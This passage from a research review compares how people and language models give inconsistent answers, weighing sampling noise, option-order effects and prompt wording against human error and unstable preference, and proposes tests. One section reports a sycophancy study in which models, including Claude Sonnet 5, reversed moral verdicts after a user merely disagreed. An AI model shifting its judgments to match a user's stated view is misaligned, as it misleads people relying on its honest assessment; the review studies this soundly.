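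The items also differ in how hard they are to rank. The gambles come from experiments designed to produce cycles in people, and neighbouring gambles are close in value. Jee and Shaw deliberately made many of their comparisons between films of similar strength. Both sets of items are more likely to produce cycles than a list that includes obvious choices. The models differ too, since the gambling studies included many small or older ones, while GPT-5.2 had only two cycles across its 12 sets of moral choices.

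Reading only the first token also means the model can't reason before it answers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how Tak and colleagues tested models on four standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. They found widespread violations, but models that used additional reasoning tokens complied substantially better. The gambling and moral studies may therefore overstate how inconsistent the same models are when they reason.

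Reasoning doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, though. Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before they answer, and all of these violated strong transitivity more than the simulations predicted. OLMo 3 7B, tested in a reasoning version, had the largest excess of violations on all four tasks, but it was also the smallest model in the study, so its size may matter more than its reasoning. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the same model on the same items with reasoning on and off.

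## Which part corresponds to human error, and which to an unstable preference?

Studies of people divide changed answers into errors and changes of preference, according to why the answer changed. Studies of models divide them into sampling noise and prompt variation, but this division depends on what the researcher kept the same, so the two sets of categories don't match one to one.

Sampling noise and prompt sensitivity can be matched to human error and unstable preference in at least four defensible ways. Few authors state any of these outright, so most of the arguments below are built from narrower claims.

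### The order-sensitive model as a human participant

A researcher who studies people would ask the question twice in one block and use the true-and-error formula to turn the rate of disagreement into an error rate. For the model that picks the poverty outcome with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, the result depends on whether the researcher keeps or swaps the order of the options the second time.

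| Second presentation | Answers disagree | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 18% | 10% |
| Order chosen at random | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed order | 82% | No solution |

The last row has no solution because independent errors can't produce that much disagreement. Suppose the model has one fixed preference and makes errors with probability $e_1$ in one order and $e_2$ in the other. Its two answers then disagree with probability

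$$e_1(1-e_2)+e_2(1-e_1)=\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

If neither error rate is above one half, the product on the right can't be negative, so the answers disagree at most 50% of the time. Error rates of 10% in one order and 90% in the other would give 82% disagreement, but a respondent who answers against their preference nine times in ten in one order isn't making occasional slips. The data also wouldn't show which order had the 90% rate.

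Reversed repeats disagree more than half the time only when the probabilities of choosing a given option in the two orders lie on opposite sides of 50%. A weaker order effect can therefore be mistaken for error. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, reversed repeats would disagree 42% of the time, and the formula would give an error rate of 30% with no sign that order was involved. In Camerer's experiment, students switched about as often whether or not the gambles had changed sides, so these human data showed little sign of an order effect.

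The researcher could instead treat the two orders as separate blocks, between which preferences may change. The formula for changes between blocks then gives $0.18 + 0.64c = 0.82$, so $c = 1$. This describes the model as having a 10% error rate and a preference that reverses whenever the options swap places. The four answers differ on whether to accept that description.

### Sampling noise as error, prompt variation as instability

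When a researcher runs the same prompt twice, the model computes practically the same scores and only the random draw differs. A draw that lands on the less likely option doesn't change the model's evaluation of the outcomes, just as pressing the wrong key doesn't change a person's evaluation. But a new prompt changes the scores before the software draws any token.

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, make a similar distinction for people. A person's true preference changes when they change how they evaluate, weigh and combine information, while accidentally pressing the wrong button is an error.

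Brousse and Radpour state half of this answer when they describe the variation across a model's runs as noise around a single judgment. *When Stability Fails* (2026) comes close to the other half. In its tests, the genes that models selected from the same data could be highly stable under each prompt but differ between prompts. The paper suggests that phrasing may act as a hidden variable in the decision. Neither paper matches the two parts to human error and an unstable preference, so the full pairing is this report's construction.

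Birnbaum and Wan also count misreading, misremembering and wrongly combining information as errors, and all of these happen before the response. So a change in the model's internal computation isn't enough to show that its preference changed. Giving extra weight to whatever comes first, for example, may be more like misreading than a change of preference.

A defender can reply that only changes in how the model evaluates the outcomes count as instability, and that habits of responding don't, but this concedes that some prompt variation isn't instability. Researchers can partly distinguish habits from changes in evaluation, because a habit should carry over to unrelated questions. *Bouba Beats Kiki* found that prompts favouring the first option when the model compared names were likely to do the same when it compared cities, and a tendency that appears in both can hardly be a preference about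 names.

The pairing also works best for single-token answers, because sampling noise in a model's reasoning can change its evaluation too.

### Prompt variation as the nearer match to human error

Running an identical prompt in a new conversation has no human equivalent, because nobody can return a person to the exact state they were in when they first answered. When a person is asked the same question again, the order and context also differ. If their answers differ within a short session, the difference still counts as error in Birnbaum and Wan's models. The closest measure for a language model would be the disagreement between runs in which the prompt's order and context also vary.

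This argument was constructed for this report, since Birnbaum and Wan write only about people. An obvious objection is that errors in their simplest models are independent from one answer to the next, whereas a prompt's effect recurs every time the researcher uses it. The order-sensitive language model will favour the first-listed outcome as much in its thousandth run as in its first.

But the effect recurs only because the researcher can restore the prompt exactly. A person's slip might be equally repeatable if someone could restore the state that led to it. If the researcher draws a new prompt at random for every answer, two answers disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the pooled choice rate. This probability never exceeds 50%, so prompt variation then behaves like independent error.

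The reply fails for a study that uses one wording throughout, because that wording may push many answers in the same direction.

### The choice probability as the preference

Both of these answers assume a definite preference that some responses depart from. This is awkward for a model that splits 60–40, because it would be in error 40% of the time even though the sampling worked as designed. We could instead say that the split is the preference, and that the model leans slightly towards one option or hasn't decided. Similarly, in a random preference model of human choice, none of the choices is an error.

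Scherrer and colleagues come closest to stating this view. They set out to quantify the preferences encoded in a model by estimating its choice probabilities. They averaged over question forms to find what the model chooses irrespective of the exact wording. Treating the differences between forms as measurement error is a natural extension of their method, but they don't make that claim.

One objection is that the choice probability depends on the temperature, and it would be strange if a user could strengthen a model's preference by changing a setting. Treating the score gap as the preference avoids this, since the temperature doesn't affect the gap when the answer is a single token.

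Prompt variation is harder to remove than sampling noise. Averaging the log-odds over both option orders removes the effect of order, but an average over wordings still depends on which wordings the researcher happened to write.

### A separate verdict for each kind of change

The remaining answer is that it depends on whether the new prompt gave the model a reason to choose differently. Swapping the order or labels of the options doesn't give it a reason, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning shouldn't either. A new framing or context might give it one.

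Wu and Xiao (2026) state this principle for one kind of decision in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They asked four models which of two simulated patients should receive priority. They argue that a change in the order in which the patients appear can't justify a different decision, but that a different value on an ordered scale in a patient's record can, if the scale tracks need. The extension to preferences, paraphrases and framing is this report's own.

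Swapping the order of the patients changed between 6.7% and 54.2% of the choices, depending on the model and the version of the task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of 0, it changed 18.2–28.1% of them. When the researchers later repeated a set of identical prompts on that model, 390 of 396 choices matched.

Sauter and Schirmer altered moral dilemmas in ways that plausibly do give a reason to answer differently. They replaced strangers with family members, described the victims' suffering vividly, or spelled out the good that breaking a moral rule would do. After averaging over wording and option order, they found that most of these changes made models 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey, 132 people moved in the same direction, by 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for the benefits. Someone who consistently believes they owe more to their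 family will answer the stranger and family versions differently without error or instability.

But somebody has to decide which changes to a prompt give a reason to answer differently, and a vivid description of suffering is a hard case. It might draw attention to something that matters, or it might only put emotional pressure on the respondent.

Wu and Xiao could tell whether a shift in choices was an error because they controlled what each field in the patient record predicted. When certain fields predicted nothing, switching their values moved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices by 24 percentage points, although it should not have moved them at all. When the same fields were informative, switching them moved its choices by 21 points, which was about right, since the shift was 23 points for a statistical model fitted to the same examples. There is no benchmark of this kind for a choice between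 less poverty and a carbon tax.

A defender can reply that doubts about vivid descriptions don't extend to option order. Researchers can report each kind of change separately, and reach a firm conclusion about order while leaving the question of framing open.

A model may also change its answer to suit the task. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of Trhlik and colleagues' comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for temperature. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold. The researchers conclude that a model has a family of stances that vary with context, but they say their study doesn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

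*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) makes the general point that a prompt influences how the model interprets its task. Similarly, a person can write what suits a school essay without changing their mind.

### Three tests that could separate the answers

The four answers agree on the order-sensitive model's choice probabilities but describe the model differently:

| Answer | Description of the order-sensitive model |
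|---|---|
| Sampling noise is error, prompt variation is instability | It has a preference that reverses with the order, and a 10% error rate |
| Prompt variation is error | It has no detectable preference, because errors are as common as correct responses |
| The choice probability is the preference | It is undecided, and the order distorts the measurement |
| The verdict depends on the change | It responds to something that gives it no reason to switch |

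If changing the prompt can reverse a model's preference and the error rate is a constant $e$, the choice probability under each prompt should be close to either $e$ or $1-e$. With 10% error, a researcher who tried thirty wordings would find most values near 0.1 or 0.9. If the model instead has one graded preference, measured with error, the values should form a single cluster.

The researcher should look for the clusters in the log-odds, because probabilities can pile up near 0 and 1 even when the log-odds have no clusters. If the log-odds were spread evenly from −4 to 4, about 45% of the prompts would have a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Greedy decoding makes the test useless, since every probability becomes 0 or 1.

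Both patterns may exist, so the answer may differ between models. Among the small models that Scherrer and colleagues tested, three were confident but inconsistent across question forms, as two clusters would be. Another three were uncertain under every form.

High repeatability alone isn't evidence of two clusters. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models built to choose directly from a list of options, using 1,700 exam questions. When the researchers asked each question eight times with the options in the same order, the models gave the same answer every time on 91.9–100% of the questions. When the researchers changed the order, the models got at least one later version wrong on 23.2–64.2% of the questions they had first answered correctly. But the researchers always took the most probable option, so the models would have repeated their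 answers even if the options had been almost equally probable.

One test is whether a new prompt reverses only close choices. If prompt variation works like noise in the comparison of values, or like measurement error around a graded preference, it should mostly reverse choices that were already close. If a prompt can switch the model to a different preference, it should sometimes reverse one-sided choices as well. The test can't distinguish noise from measurement error, because both predict the same thing.

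Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options caused more flips when the top two options were close. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested a different change, a user's disagreement. They asked 11 models whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly, and sampled 21 answers per story from each model to measure how close each judgment was. They then replayed a conversation containing the model's usual answer, with and without an added line in which the user expressed the opposite opinion.

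Across ten of the models, the added line changed answers much more often when the original 21 answers were split. Its effect was 39.7 percentage points larger for stories with at least four answers in the minority than for stories where all 21 agreed.

Close choices don't explain all of the changed answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the user's disagreement raised the rate of changed answers by 17.5 percentage points even on stories where the model had given the same answer in all 21 samples. In one story, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. The model called this acceptable in all 21 samples, then called it wrong after the user disagreed.

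Some of these choices may have been closer to even than they looked, since 21 matching answers are compatible with a minority probability of up to 13%. A user's opinion may also be a reason to reconsider, so the result doesn't show that a neutral rewording could have the same effect.

Sauter and Schirmer found that models more inclined to follow moral rules shifted about as much under new contexts as other models did. This result compares averages across models and doesn't show on which dilemmas the answers changed, so it is only tentative evidence that a firm preference does little to prevent such shifts.

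*Does the reversal last?* A slip should not affect the next answer, while a changed preference should persist for a while. In people, Birnbaum and Wan report fewer reversals between blocks close together in time than between blocks further apart. They explain this with a model in which the parameters behind a person's preferences drift gradually. Separate runs of a language model can't show such drift because each one starts afresh, so the test has to take place within a conversation.

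Huang and Zhang asked models to answer again without any disagreement from the user. If the earlier answer had no effect, the second would be a new draw, and an answer that a model gives only 20% of the time would change 80% of the time. Such minority answers changed only 53% as often as they would under new draws when the conversation contained only a verdict, and 37–40% as often when it also contained reasons.

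This persistence doesn't require a lasting preference, since the words in the conversation seem to be enough to produce it. When the researchers had the model write reasons separately and then inserted them into the conversation, the model persisted about as firmly as it did with its original text.

Persistence can make an undecided model look as if its preference changes between conversations. Suppose a model splits 50–50 at the start of each conversation and, when asked again in the same conversation, changes its answer 40% as often as a new draw would. Its answers disagree 20% of the time within a conversation and 50% of the time between conversations. The analysis used for people, with each conversation treated as a block, would estimate an error rate of 11% and a preference that changed in half of the comparisons between conversations. In fact, the first answer in each conversation was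 random, and later answers tended to match it because it was already in the text.

Unusual answers are also easy to undo. When the conversation contained a minority answer, a line of disagreement from the user made nine of ten models return to their usual answer more often, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points, and the content of the line made little difference. We would expect this if the minority answer were a slip, but also if the model simply drew again from the same probabilities.

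### What a fair comparison with people needs

For a fair comparison, people and models should get the same kind of repeat, so if people see the options swapped half the time, the model should too. Birnbaum and Wan treat two presentations as replications only if a researcher could exchange them without consequence. Reversed options can meet this condition for a respondent who ignores order, but not for an order-sensitive model, so the condition should be checked separately for people and models. The simplest check is to use both same-order and reversed-order repeats and compare how often the answers disagree in each.

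The comparison also has to match what people and models can remember of their earlier answers. A researcher could put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, with the same questions between repeats as people get and the model's earlier answers left in. But a model can reread those answers in full and a person usually can't, so it would be best to run the model both with and without them. The difference would show how much of the model's consistency comes from seeing its earlier answers. People can't be tested without memory, though long gaps between repeats come closer to that.

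A model's repeated answers should also be compared with one person's repeated answers. *CogGym* (2026) found that repeated runs at a temperature of 1 recovered 72% of the variability across people for GPT-5.2 but only 10% for Claude Opus. This doesn't show whether either model is steadier than an individual, because the human variability is between different people.

People and models also need to be compared on the same statistic. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports correlations of 0.716 to 0.931 between people's scores on two occasions, but for each model it uses the variance of scores over 100 runs. A retest correlation depends partly on how much people differ from one another, so it can't be compared with the variance of one model's scores. The study also reports that individual participants' variance was close to zero. This is a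 more suitable comparison, though people may remember their earlier answers when retested, while the model's 100 runs are independent.

Finally, the choices should be about equally close for people and the model. If a pair of gambles is nearly a tie for people but one-sided for the model, the model will reverse less often even if its choices are just as noisy.

### Studies that tested both people and models

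*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting these conditions. It compares nine models, mostly sampled at a temperature of 1, with people on identical repeats, paraphrases and reversed options.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated personality item | 73% | 54–99%, with seven of nine above people |
| Same answer to a paraphrased question about values | 85% | 90% for one model, 100% for the other eight |
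| Shift in one answer's share when the options are reversed | −4.4 points | From −10.6 to +0.5 points among the four models reported |

Most of these models answered more consistently than people when a question was repeated or paraphrased. The many studies of prompt sensitivity might lead us to expect the opposite, but these models had the advantage of answering as particular people, often from a profile that the researchers supplied. A detailed profile may leave little room for the answer to vary. In tasks that ran as a sequence, the models could also see their own earlier answers.

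The order test compares the shares of people or simulated people who chose an answer under each order, rather than counting reversals. Reversals in opposite directions would cancel, so a shift near zero doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same.

Stable answers weren't always coherent, either. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to identical personality items 93% of the time, but it agreed with both or rejected both of two opposing statements 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people.

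*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used tests of sexism, racism and morality that have alternate forms, which are different versions designed to measure the same thing. Most models' consistency across the forms was within the normal human range. Reversing the answer options made the models much less consistent, but the study compared this result with perfect consistency instead of a human range, on the grounds that order doesn't change the meaning. That is a reasonable standard for how a respondent should answer, but it doesn't show whether people would have been more consistent.

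Brousse and Radpour had Llama 3.3 70B and 108 people rate the same sentences on four versions of a scale that differed in direction and layout. Both the people and the model rated the "only" sentences higher than the "even" sentences on every version. However, each person used only one version, so the study can compare group averages but can't show how often an individual would have changed their answer. Sauter and Schirmer's survey has the same limit, because each participant saw only one version of a dilemma.

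None of these studies repeated forced choices with both people and models, in the same order and in reverse, while matching how much each could remember of their earlier choices. Such an experiment would show whether people ever pick a different option more than half the time when the order is reversed, as the order-sensitive model does.
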